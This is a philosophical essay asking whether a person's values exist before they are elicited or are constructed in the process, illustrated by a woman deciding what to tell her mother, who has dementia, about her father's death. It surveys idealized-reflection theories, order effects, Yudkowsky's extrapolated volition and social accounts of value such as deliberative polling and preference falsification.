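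Sometimes the weighing does not produce a winner. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, defines a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some relevant respects, but neither seems at least as good as the other overall. To test whether this happens because the chooser lacks information, Chang uses a choice on which the chooser is the authority. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet. But you may still find that neither is better. In that case, the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good.

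The same reasoning applies to Maria. Suppose she can make the truth gentler by bringing her parents' wedding photograph, and she is sure this is better than telling the truth without it. If truth and comfort had been equally good options, adding the photograph should have led her to choose truth, so if she is still torn, they were not equally good.

Chang says that such options can still be compared, because they are "on a par", which she treats as a fourth way two things can compare. The lack of a common unit doesn't make the choice hard, since a lifetime's achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being than an apple pie does, even though nobody could say by how many units.

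An experimenter might suspect that Maria's judgement is noisy, since people change their answers to similar questions within minutes. Chang suggests making the improvement bigger until it clearly exceeds any margin of error. This deals with small errors, but it has a limit, because a large enough improvement would settle the choice. Other philosophers say that it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang rejects this because it would then always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and hard choices don't feel like that. Her reply seems too quick, since Maria may agonise over an indeterminate choice because she will lose something that matters whichever way she goes. Parity would still matter for the determinacy claim, because every fact about what Maria values could be definite and the question of what to tell her mother would still have no single correct answer.

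According to Chang, a person whose reasons have run out in this way can commit herself to one option instead of tossing a coin, and she can make something a reason by willing it to be one. In an example Chang uses elsewhere, you commit yourself to a man called Harry, and his need for a kidney becomes a reason for you to give him one of yours. Maria might commit herself to being a daughter who never leaves her mother alone with that news. This would be constitutive construction, because the commitment would give Maria a reason to comfort her mother that she did not have before.

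Critics reply that the commitment is arbitrary, because nothing beforehand favoured it over its rival. That is true, but the arbitrariness has limits. On Chang's view, commitment can settle a matter only where a person's other reasons leave it open, so Maria could not make it right to frighten her mother by committing herself to doing so. The arbitrariness still matters for elicitation, because if Maria had committed herself to telling the truth, that answer would have been just as correct. An interviewer who gently pushed her towards comfort at that moment would therefore have helped to choose her value, even though he would not have made her say anything false.

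### Growing into a value

Chang's chooser already understands her options. But people also come to care about things whose worth they can't yet see, a process the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She finds the symphonies dull and may have to bribe herself with chocolate to stay awake. Callard calls her reason for going proleptic, meaning that she acts on it expecting to understand it better later. It can't be the full value of the music, which she doesn't grasp yet, and it isn't the chocolate.

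This helps with an old puzzle about changing one's own values. If a person's existing values give her sufficient reason to adopt a new one, the new value seems to be only an application of the old ones. If they don't, adopting it seems arbitrary. Callard answers that the aspirant grasps the new value only partly and tries to grasp it fully. She judges her efforts by the standard she is trying to reach, so she can see that she is doing badly, as the music student knows that she doesn't yet hear what others hear.

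Maria might meet a man at a carers' group who, when his wife is looking for someone, never corrects her or invents a story, but asks her to tell him more about that person. Maria senses that he is doing something worthwhile and begins to copy him, clumsily. If an interviewer now asks whether she values what he does, "yes" would claim too much and "no" would be false, because she is still trying to value it. A score of seven on a questionnaire would wrongly count her as already valuing it.

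Callard's description would also fit someone whom a sect is slowly recruiting. He has an inkling of something fine, imitates people who seem to have it, and later understands why they live as they do. His later self approves of the change, just as the music lover's does. The approval of the person one becomes therefore can't be enough to show that one has learned to see a real value. (Whether some more careful kind of reflection could show it is a separate question.)

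John Dewey gave action a larger part in the process. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he distinguished prizing something, or holding it dear, from appraising it, or judging it by what it takes to get it and what follows from it. People begin to appraise when something has gone wrong and they can no longer rely on habit. They then form a plan for putting the trouble right, which Dewey called an end-in-view, and revise that end as they learn what the means require. Dewey used Charles Lamb's comic story about roast pork to show why it is foolish to fix ends without regard to means. In the story, people discover the dish when a house burns down with pigs inside it, and afterwards they burn down houses whenever they want to eat it.

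On Dewey's account, Maria's first answer is something like a hypothesis. She decides that keeping her mother calm is what matters, and says that her father is at the shops. Her mother is calm for ten minutes and then goes to wait at the door. Maria stops wanting calm for its own sake and now wants her mother not to be left waiting. She learns this by acting on her answer, and more questioning beforehand might never have revealed it.

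Experience can correct an end in this way only if the person already cares about some of the results. Maria learns something from seeing her mother at the door because she cares how her mother feels. Someone who cared only about a quiet afternoon could watch the same scene and conclude that the story had worked. Dewey would say that this person's end could also be tested by its further consequences for them and others. But each test relies on some concern that is not being tested at the time, so the method works better for revising values one by one than for giving values to someone who has none.

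### Perhaps Maria knew all along

A realist about Maria's value will say that she already had it before the interview. For years she had minded when people waited in vain, and the interview only helped her say so. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", although few can state the rule. A linguist who states it for them adds nothing to the rule they were already following.

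English speakers apply their rule to new adjectives without hesitation, and the parallel works where a person's conduct was equally regular before she had the words. If Maria had reliably hurried to anyone left waiting, and treated other kinds of distress differently, the realist would be right about her. But if her earlier reactions fitted several principles, and she started treating some cases alike only because of the sentence, then she found part of the value and made the rest. The realist can be right about only some of a person's values.

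Another kind of realism concerns what is worth valuing. It may be a fact that leaving someone to wait for the dead is bad, whatever Maria thinks. Taylor is sympathetic to this view, and Meijer describes his later work as criticising rivals for neglecting "the objectivity of the good". But Maria could discover that something is worth upholding without having upheld it before. Someone who realises late in life that animals matter has found something out, even though she did not hold that value before.

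### What a feeling of recognition is worth

Maria said the sentence was what she had always felt. A sceptic will reply that people feel this about almost anything. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which he had taken largely from an astrology book. Each student believed the sketch was an individual one based on a test they had filled in, and on average they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. Bem and McConnell's students likewise misremembered their new opinions as old ones.

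The sceptic is right that the feeling proves very little, and a defender of articulation should stop relying on it. Maria's sentence is supported instead by the fact that it could have turned out to be wrong. Forer's sketches were vague enough to fit nearly everyone, whereas "nobody should have to wait alone for someone who isn't coming" implies that certain situations should trouble her more than others. An interviewer could also offer her an equally attractive rival sentence and see whether she turns it down. Better still, he could ask her sister, who hasn't heard either sentence, which of several past incidents upset Maria most. If the sister's memories fit the rival better, Maria's sense of recognition is not a good reason to keep her own version. This checking is slow, and most interviews end when the person says "yes, that's it".

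### People who don't interpret themselves

Galen Strawson challenged the idea that people are their own interpreters in "Against Narrativity" (2004). Many philosophers, including Taylor, had claimed that people understand their lives as stories, or that they ought to. Strawson replied that some people don't, and that they can still live perfectly good lives. People he calls Diachronic naturally think of their present self as having existed in the distant past and continuing into the distant future. Episodic people, including Strawson himself, don't think this way and have little interest in shaping their lives into a story. He also warns that people who keep retelling their past tend to smooth and embellish it, so they may understand themselves less well the more they retell it.

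The reply is that self-interpretation need not take the form of a story. Taylor's contemporary Paul Ricoeur called narrative a privileged form of self-interpretation "among other signs and symbols" (quoted in Laitinen's *Charles Taylor and Paul Ricoeur on Self Interpretations and Narrative Identity*, 2014). Taylor's claim about strong evaluation is also separate from his claim about stories. According to Laitinen's *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), Taylor holds that people without any framework of strong evaluations would be in a crisis, unable to function as agents. An Episodic person is not a counterexample to that claim. Strawson himself makes a judgement about better and worse ways of living when he objects that the narrative ideal needlessly distresses people who don't fit it and gives them a poorer idea of how one might live.

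His warning about retelling is harder to answer. If every account of oneself tends to become tidier than the life it describes, an interviewer who keeps asking for a clearer version may lead a person away from her value, and she will probably sound increasingly certain. The risk is greatest for people who seldom explain themselves. Maria's sister might have steered their mother towards the garden every afternoon for a year without asking herself why. Her first attempt at a reason could easily be less accurate than a record of those afternoons.

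## Is there one answer that careful reflection would reach?

Maria's answers change with the question, and her sister has never worked out why she steers their mother towards the garden. A defender of the determinacy claim can accept both facts and still hold that each sister's values fix one correct answer, the one she would give if she knew the relevant facts, could picture them vividly and had plenty of time. There can be a fact about how such reflection would end even if it never happens, just as a glass is fragile even if it never falls.

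### An ideal imagination and an ideal adviser

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), the philosopher David Lewis argues that something is a value if people would tend to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something, Lewis means wanting to want it, so an addict who wants his drug but hates wanting it doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when people imagine the thing as fully and accurately as possible. Maria would have to picture her mother hearing the news, and her mother waiting at the door after a comforting story, before we asked which reply she wanted herself to favour.

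Peter Railton set stricter conditions in "Moral Realism" (1986), in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He imagines an improved version of an actual person, A. This version, A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means, and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. We ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want him to want clear fluids.

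The question is what A+ would want for A, because the two have different needs. A fully informed Maria would have no use for a leaflet on dementia, but the actual Maria might need one badly. A theory based on what the informed Maria wanted for herself would imply that the leaflet is worthless to the actual Maria. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy.

Lewis analysed what is valuable, and Railton analysed what is good for a person, so neither theory is directly about what someone already values. To use them to defend the determinacy claim, we have to assume that Maria's real value is the one she would have under ideal conditions. That assumption is doubtful if the conditions would give her new concerns. For example, someone who would come to love opera after imagining it fully doesn't love it yet. The assumption is more plausible if reflection only sorts out concerns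 she already has, such as honesty and kindness.

### Why improve the conditions at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges theories on which a person's attitudes make things valuable. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a watch with a weak battery can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a reading from a dying battery would be just as correct. Similarly, if Maria's attitudes determine what matters for her, it is unclear why her tired and ill-informed attitudes shouldn't determine it too.

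Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours and varies the order. These precautions are meant to show her what each flavour is really like, so nobody has to know beforehand which one ought to win. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. Maria may want to tell the truth because she pictures her mother nodding sadly and going back to her tea. If her mother would actually scream, Maria doesn't want what telling the truth would involve.

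This is a good reason to correct Maria's beliefs about her options. But it doesn't determine how she should weigh them once she understands them, which was her difficulty from the start.

### An adviser who has lived every life

Sobel had himself argued against the idea of a fully informed adviser in 1994. To compare different lives, the adviser must know what living each one would be like, and a description can't convey an experience unlike any she has had. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. For example, once she has kissed someone in one life, she can't experience the first kiss of the next life as someone who had never kissed anyone would. She could lose her memory after each life and regain all her memories at the end, but the shock might distort her judgement. She might even find ordinary human life so limited that she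 would think her original self better off dead.

Defenders can reply that the limits of human memory needn't apply to every possible mind, and that an adviser could be right about most comparisons without being perfect. The objection is also weaker for Maria, who has to compare only a few replies to one question and has already seen how her mother reacts to some of them. But her mother hears of the death each time as if for the first time. Like a first kiss, that experience isn't available to an adviser who remembers the earlier times, so the adviser would have to imagine it, as Maria does.

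Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The first concerns a person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, so an adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that she had no character of her own from which to prefer one. The second is that the adviser may be a stranger to the person she advises. A person without empathy may not care what a highly empathetic adviser wants for her, just as a chocolate-hater has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

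Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Norlin adds that whether real people would care about the adviser's wishes is an empirical matter. The objections also apply only to advisers who know everything. An adviser who knew everything Maria could know would be much less alien. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) defends full information by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If Maria already wishes she were more patient, a more patient adviser needn't be alien to her.

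A less idealized adviser is easier to believe in, but more possible advisers fit that description. Maria could become calm and well informed in many ways, and the resulting versions of her might disagree.

### The same two stories in a different order

Suppose Maria gives honesty a weight of 0.5 and tells her mother the truth only if the weight is above 0.5. She then hears two accurate accounts. A nurse describes her mother's distress whenever someone breaks the news, which halves the weight. Some former patients describe learning that their families had deceived them, which adds 0.3.

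| Order | Start | After the first account | After the second account | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distress, then deception | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Tell the truth |
| Deception, then distress | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Comfort her |

Maria ends up with the same information either way, but she reaches opposite verdicts. This happens because one account multiplies the weight and the other adds to it. If the starting weight is w, one account multiplies it by k and the other adds a, the two results are

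multiply first: kw + a

add first: k(w + a)

They differ by a(1 − k), which here is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If both accounts had added or subtracted a fixed amount, the order would not have mattered. So whether reflection has a single end point depends on both what there is to learn and how a person responds to it.

More reflection might not lead Maria to one answer. If she kept hearing the two accounts in turn, and each always had the same effect, her weight would end up alternating between about 0.6 after hearing from the former patients and about 0.3 after hearing from the nurse, so her verdict would depend on which account she heard last.

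A defender of determinacy may call this a bias that an ideal thinker would correct, but if Maria's own reflection fixes the right weight for honesty, there is no other standard for it to be biased away from. It would be a bias if she were weighing evidence about a fact. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a painting is a forgery, then learns one thing that halves the odds and another, independent of it, that triples them. She should end with odds of three to two whichever she learns first, because there is a fact about the painting and each piece of evidence bears on it to a certain degree. The ice cream taster's remedy doesn't help Maria either. The taster rinses her mouth because the first flavour stops her from tasting the second properly, but Maria may understand both accounts perfectly.

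Maria could also consider both accounts together, but she would still need a way to combine them. Averaging the two results gives 0.475, which favors comfort, but nothing in the example makes averaging the correct method.

The numbers are invented, and real people may respond to such accounts more steadily. But some evidence suggests that experience doesn't always make people's answers converge. In the noise auctions described earlier, groups that started from different prices had not converged after nine rounds. That experiment varied the starting point, not the order, and it concerned prices, so it supports the example only indirectly.

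Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, because different people may not be disposed to respond in the same way. Order dependence creates the same problem within one person, and the choice itself can do so too. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. If Maria would come to regret whichever reply she gave, we couldn't use her later judgement to determine which was better.

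### What follows from what Maria already values

The order in which Maria considers things would stop mattering if the right answer depended on what her values imply rather than on where reflection happened to take her, because the same premises imply the same conclusion in any order.

Michael Smith (1989) hopes to find moral principles that hold for every rational person. He compares morality with the principle that someone who wants an end should want the means to it. If it is equally a principle of reason that relieving another person's pain is desirable, other things being equal, then anyone who deliberates rationally will acquire some desire to relieve pain. Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case he would accept a relativist theory. Even if the principle about pain is valid, it doesn't settle Maria's problem, because it holds only when other things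 are equal. Her mother's pain is a reason to comfort her, but a similar principle about deception could count against doing so. Maria would need another principle to decide which counts for more.

Sharon Street's constructivism, set out in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) and later papers, relies only on the values a particular person already has. It starts from her practical standpoint, which is everything she takes to be valuable or to give her a reason to act. A claim about what she has reason to do is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values, given the facts. Part of this test comes from what it means to value something. For example, someone who says she must catch a train and knows she has to leave now to catch it, but sees no reason at all to leave, doesn't really think she must catch it.

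Slovic and Street mean different things by "construction". For Slovic, constructing a preference is a psychological event that happens at a particular time and that an experimenter can influence with a random number. Street describes a relation between a person's values and a conclusion, which can follow from those values even if nobody draws it. Maria could therefore construct an answer in Slovic's sense during an interview and still get it wrong in Street's sense, because it conflicts with most of what she cares about. Someone could also accept all of Slovic's evidence and reject Street's theory, perhaps because they believe some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks.

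Critics often object that, on Street's theory, a perfectly consistent sadist would have reason to torture people. Street accepts this. It matters less for elicitation, since we want to know what the sadist values, not whether he ought to value it. A more serious difficulty is that a person's standpoint may be incomplete. If Maria values both honesty and kindness, and nothing else she values ranks them in this situation, her values don't determine which she should follow. The value she holds more deeply could settle it, but she may not hold either more deeply. Street's theory removes the effect of order, but it sometimes gives no answer.

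### Who decides how to reflect?

In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been inclined to accept a view like Lewis's, asks what makes one way of reflecting the ideal one. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If he read it, he would say that it had opened his eyes, but now he considers it brainwashing. It is unclear whether his ideal reflection should include reading the book.

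More information doesn't settle the matter, because a fully informed person still has to decide how much weight to give her intuitions and how much to give a simple theory that conflicts with them. Deferring to her present views about how to reflect has problems too, because she may be torn about that, and she could never discover that her views were mistaken if they were always decisive. Deferring to the views she would have after ideal reflection is circular, and that test is also too easy to pass, since successful brainwashing would leave her grateful for it.

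Carlsmith takes Rosati's stranger to an extreme with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and he cannot explain why in terms ordinary Joe would understand. Ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies. By hypothesis, ordinary Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but he would also expect to agree if the process had corrupted him.

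In the end Carlsmith treats these hypothetical selves as advisers whom a person may trust to different degrees. In his view, the person eventually has to decide for herself what to stand for. This is close to Chang's idea of commitment, and critics can call it arbitrary for the same reason. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out reply, though he notes that people care which option they choose in such cases, unlike when they choose between two identical tins.

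### A proposal that needs people to converge

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where these wishes agreed. For example, if Fred asked for box A because he wanted a diamond that was really in box B, the system would give him box B.

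Yudkowsky expected harder cases and named several of the difficulties. "Spread" means that we can't predict where the extrapolation will end, as with Maria's two verdicts. "Muddle" covers wishes that contradict themselves, such as preferring whichever reply one didn't give. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, which would be very hard in galaxy Joe's case. Yudkowsky wanted the system to require much more agreement before doing something for people than before stopping something they would regret.

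So the proposal gives positive instructions only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. If they mostly diverge, the system should mostly leave things alone. That precaution is sensible when nothing has to be done, but when Maria's mother asks where her husband is, even silence is a reply. The proposal also faces Carlsmith's question about which way of reflecting counts. Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated, which is circular in the same way.

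### A bounded range of answers

There are possibilities between a single correct answer and complete arbitrariness. We can call an answer settled if every acceptable way of reflecting leads to it. If Maria had started with a weight of 0.3, she would have ended at 0.45 or 0.30, depending on the order of the accounts, and comforted her mother in either case. Her values would then have settled the answer. With her actual starting weight of 0.5, they leave two answers open.

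Maria's values still rule out many answers. Suppose somebody suggests telling Maria's mother that her husband has run off with another woman. This is false and cruel, so Maria would reject it however she weighed honesty against kindness. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his possible ideal selves, few of whom would devote themselves to eating bricks. They could disagree about a great deal and still agree that some ways of spending his life would be a mistake.

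A dispositional theorist can accept that careful reflection might lead to any of a bounded range of answers. Lewis probably would have accepted this, since *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) reports that he took moral dilemmas seriously, including those in which a single virtue requires conflicting actions. Kindness may require Maria both to calm her mother now and to avoid leaving her waiting at the door all afternoon. If so, imagining her options with perfect accuracy would make the dilemma clearer to Maria without resolving it.

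Wide indeterminacy would be much worse for anyone trying to learn what people value, because acceptable ways of reflecting could lead Maria almost anywhere, including to not caring whether her mother suffers. How wide the range is depends on which ways of reflecting we accept. Sobel's argument for accurate information gives us a principled reason to exclude lies and false memories, but not Carlsmith's novel, which is accurate. We could exclude the novel by requiring that Maria approve of each step before she takes it, but her present attitudes would then influence the result, and some borderline cases would remain. This is a serious problem for a theory that there is one authoritative answer, but a much smaller one for a claim about roughly which answers reflection could reach.

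Nobody can carry out ideal reflection, so the evidence about how much it would change people's values is indirect. People's broad priorities usually stay fairly stable through years of new experience, which suggests that learning new things doesn't easily overturn their values. But ordinary experience rarely includes anything as powerful as Carlsmith's novel, and people tend to avoid books and company that might change them.

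An interviewer can't test both orders on Maria, because she can hear the nurse's account for the first time only once. But he could give the accounts in opposite orders to two randomly chosen groups of people in her position. If the order changed many of their verdicts, he should be wary of telling Maria that her answer was what she had valued all along.

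## Do values belong to individuals or to the groups they live in?

So far Maria has done most of her reflecting alone, with imaginary versions of herself as advisers. In ordinary life people reflect with relatives, colleagues and neighbours, in words they learned from others. According to the privacy claim, Maria's values nevertheless belong to her and don't depend on a conversation or a community. Critics reply that values are social. This could mean that people learn values from others, that values would have no content without other people, or that a group holds them.

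The privacy claim is compatible with people learning their values from others. If Maria's father taught her to ride a bicycle, the skill is still hers, and so is her honesty if he taught her that. The claim is threatened only if her values would have no content without other people, or if they belong to the group rather than to her.

### Norms for showing that something matters

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in many ways. They love their children, respect their colleagues and honour their dead, and each of these involves its own pattern of feeling, thought and conduct. To value something in one of these ways, a person must be able to express that attitude in her conduct. Her conduct expresses the attitude only if others could recognise it, which they can do only through shared norms, such as standing when a judge enters. Anderson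 concludes that a person can value something in one of these ways only if the people around her maintain norms for expressing it.

In *Making Sense of Value*, Piper (1996) accepts this for honouring, which is a public act much like promising. But people can love or admire someone and hide it, or fail to find a way to show it. Piper describes a television commercial in which a man gives a woman a small box over a candlelit dinner. She expects a ring and finds a ceramic pin of a clown's face. He has expressed his affection badly, but he may still love her. Anderson also concedes that a society can lack the norms its members need to express what they value on reflection, and says they should then invent some. Piper points out that people who have such values before the norms exist cannot need the norms to have them.

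A weaker version of Anderson's argument survives, in which some values, though not all, depend on other people's customs. The clown pin could go wrong only because there are customs about small boxes at candlelit dinners. Similarly, if Maria wants to honour her father's memory, what she wants depends on how people around her mourn. But wanting her mother not to be frightened doesn't depend on customs.

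A community can supply the content of people's values and still judge badly. *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), a review in the journal *Hypatia* of Anderson's book of the same name, argues that her social account of rationality cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. To reject her neighbours' racism, a person must be able to hold a value that they don't.

### Voting against one's own shopping

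In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), Mark Sagoff contrasts what people want as consumers with what they judge right as citizens, using himself as the example. He once saved fifty dollars by having traffic tickets fixed, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He bought drinks in disposable bottles while urging his state senator to ban them. He supported the Endangered Species Act although he had no use for the Colorado squawfish.

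Sagoff's students gave him similar examples. He asked a class about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. In *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), he recalls that only about six students had visited the valley or expected to while it remained undeveloped. Many more liked the sound of the resort, yet almost all of them thought it wrong to build it. At another seminar, which he describes in *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000), he provoked students by proposing to auction the Gettysburg battlefield. When one objected, he offered to count her objection by measuring what she would pay to prevent the sale. She answered that she had said what society ought to do, which had nothing to do with what would make her better off.

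The economist Raymond Kopp disagrees. In his reply to Sagoff, in Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, he argues that preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society, so economists can count the student's view along with her other preferences. But counting her view is different from judging whether it is right. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, repeats Sagoff's comparison with a court that decides whether a defendant is guilty by finding out which verdict the jurors would prefer. Jurors do have preferences, but a court asks them to judge the evidence.

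Keat also doubts that the consumer is the private half of a person and the citizen the public half. People learn from their culture to want cars and foreign holidays, just as they learn to care about wild rivers. On his account, the conflict is between two sets of shared values, and people have to resolve it as citizens.

Sagoff's examples show that a value can be about a community without belonging to one. The Gettysburg student was judging what the country owed its dead, and she reached that judgement herself, though her teacher disagreed. The examples also show that one person may give interviewers different answers in different roles. Maria might tell her own mother comforting stories and still vote for a law that forbids care homes to lie to residents.

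### A rule for the whole care home

Suppose the home where Maria's mother lives proposes that staff should never correct a resident who asks for a dead husband or wife. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought norms like this need a different kind of justification from values. A person or a community can justify a value by asking what is good for them, given who they are, but a moral norm binds everyone it affects, so each of them must be able to accept it.

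Habermas's discourse ethics therefore treats a norm as valid only if everyone affected could approve of it as a participant in a practical discussion. Ideally, nobody is shut out or threatened, and only the better argument counts. *Habermas' Theory of Discourse Ethics* explains that the discussion tests norms people propose rather than generating them. Habermas (1998) argues that everyone concerned must deliberate together, because each has to examine the norm from everyone else's perspective. If Maria tried this alone, she would imagine herself as a resident and ask how she would like to be treated. She might easily overlook a resident who would hate to be deceived, or a night nurse who has to remember eleven different stories.

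Her mother, however, can no longer take part in such a discussion, so somebody has to speak for her. The theory then has to rely on one person imagining another's view.

The argument concerns how people justify norms and leaves open who holds values. Participants would have nothing to discuss if they brought no concerns of their own. Gaon, in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"* (1998), criticises Habermas for presupposing an abstract and "unencumbered" individual, although his theory is supposed to make morality social. Blunden (2003) objects that the theory separates discussion from the collaboration and conflict that give people something to discuss.

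### Fame on Gawa

The anthropologist David Graeber's theory of value centres on collaboration and conflict. In *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001), he describes value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, usually through something that others recognise, such as money, a title or a ceremony.

One of his main sources is Nancy Munn's study of Gawa, an island off Papua New Guinea. A Gawan gains nothing by eating his own yams. If he gives them to visitors from another island, he gains partners who will later host him, and through them he can enter the kula, an exchange of shell ornaments around a ring of islands. As shells pass through his hands, people he has never met hear his name. His gardening matters to him partly because it can lead to that fame, and a shell would mean little to someone who had never heard of the exchange.

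This is the best case for values that need other people to have content, since nobody can be famous alone. But Maria's sister steers their mother towards the garden when nobody is watching, and their mother soon forgets it. Graeber could reply that the audience may exist only in her imagination. If an imagined audience is enough, though, the value depends only on what she once learned from an actual community.

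Graeber also thought that people struggle over what counts as valuable, which makes it hard to say what "the community" values. The dispute has reached computer science, where Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw on Graeber in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They report that most of the papers they reviewed treat values as individual, though their annotators agreed little better than chance on this question.

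### A committee that believes what most of its members deny

Graeber's theory doesn't require groups to hold values of their own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have explained precisely how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three people at the care home vote on whether staff may comfort Maria's mother with a story.

| | Would the truth distress her badly? | Would bad distress justify a story? | So may staff tell the story? |
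| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chaplain | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. If the committee wants a consistent policy, it can follow the majority's answers to the first two questions and allow the story, even though two of the three members think allowing it is wrong. The committee may then cite the policy for years, and even criticise staff who break it.

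So a group can hold a standard that most of its members reject, but the members still hold values of their own. The chaplain, for example, still thinks that distress doesn't justify a lie, and nobody could learn that from the committee's policy.

### What changes when people talk

If values depend on conversation, people should give different answers after a good one. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what a representative sample of the public would think after learning about an issue and discussing it. In September 2019, he and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend event called America in One Room. The voters read briefing papers with arguments on both sides, questioned experts, and met in small mixed groups with moderators to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment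 and foreign policy. Nobody asked them to agree, and they filled in confidential questionnaires before and after the event, as did a control group of more than 800 people who stayed at home.

Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans who attended a weekend event on politics moved closer together on most of the questions that had divided them most. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government savings account for every newborn, fell from about 60% to about 20%. The control group changed much less. People who agree to attend such an event may be unusually open to persuasion, so it might have moved other voters less.

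Conformity could explain some of this. In a mixed group, people who drift towards the average opinion also drift towards one another. If half the group rates a policy 8 and half rates it 2, and everyone moves a fifth of the way to the average of 5, the two sides end closer together, at 7.4 and 2.6, even if nobody has heard a good argument. But this kind of drift doesn't change the group's average. The Democrats' support for baby bonds probably ended below the whole group's starting average, so something in the papers or discussions must have counted against the bonds.

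Discussion can make people who already agree more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put 63 Coloradans into ten groups, some made up of liberals from Boulder and others of conservatives from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Most liberals became more liberal and most conservatives more conservative, even in the answers they gave privately afterwards, so they can't have shifted merely to look agreeable. But most of the arguments people hear in a like-minded group favour one side, so even someone who weighs each argument fairly may become more extreme.

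Other changes come from information and need no discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury about a rough road through the Australian rainforest. They reported in 2003 that the jurors' views changed more while they were visiting the site, reading and hearing witnesses than while they were deliberating together. A voter who learns that a policy is expensive can stop supporting it without changing any value. The questions in America in One Room were about policies, so the results are weak evidence that anyone's values changed.

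A study that Jasper Kenter and his colleagues published in 2011 dealt more directly with values. They asked villagers in the Solomon Islands to choose between ways of managing their forest that had different effects and costs. At first, the villagers' choices implied that they would give up about 30% of household income for the benefits of the forest. After group exercises about how the forest supported their lives, they refused to trade its most important benefits at any price on offer. They may have learned facts about the forest, or the discussion may have reminded them of a shared conviction that some things are not for sale. They may also have become embarrassed to name a price.

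Kenter and a larger group of researchers later noted that "shared values" can mean the principles of a culture, the conclusions a group reaches by deliberating, or an individual's concern for other people. The Solomon Islands result could reflect any of these. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the villagers again, separately and some time later. Someone who had only gone along with the group should then be willing to name a price.

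### Ten citizens and a revolution

The best evidence that values are private comes from people who value one thing and say another. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) is his main study of it. On his account, a person speaking in public weighs how much her words will affect the outcome, how others will treat her, and how much it hurts to be untrue to herself. In a large society her words rarely affect the outcome, so she often hides her view to avoid disapproval. Others then take what she says as further evidence of what people think.

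Kuran used an example to explain why hardly anyone foresaw the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe. Imagine ten citizens who all dislike the government. One will protest whatever happens. Two will join once 20% of the population is protesting, six others need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the last needs 100%. With one protester, only 10% are protesting, so nobody joins. Suppose one of the two who needed 20% has a bad day and now needs only 10%. He joins, which makes 20%, so the other joins, which makes 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Their opinion of the government has barely changed, but an observer would think the whole country had suddenly changed its mind.

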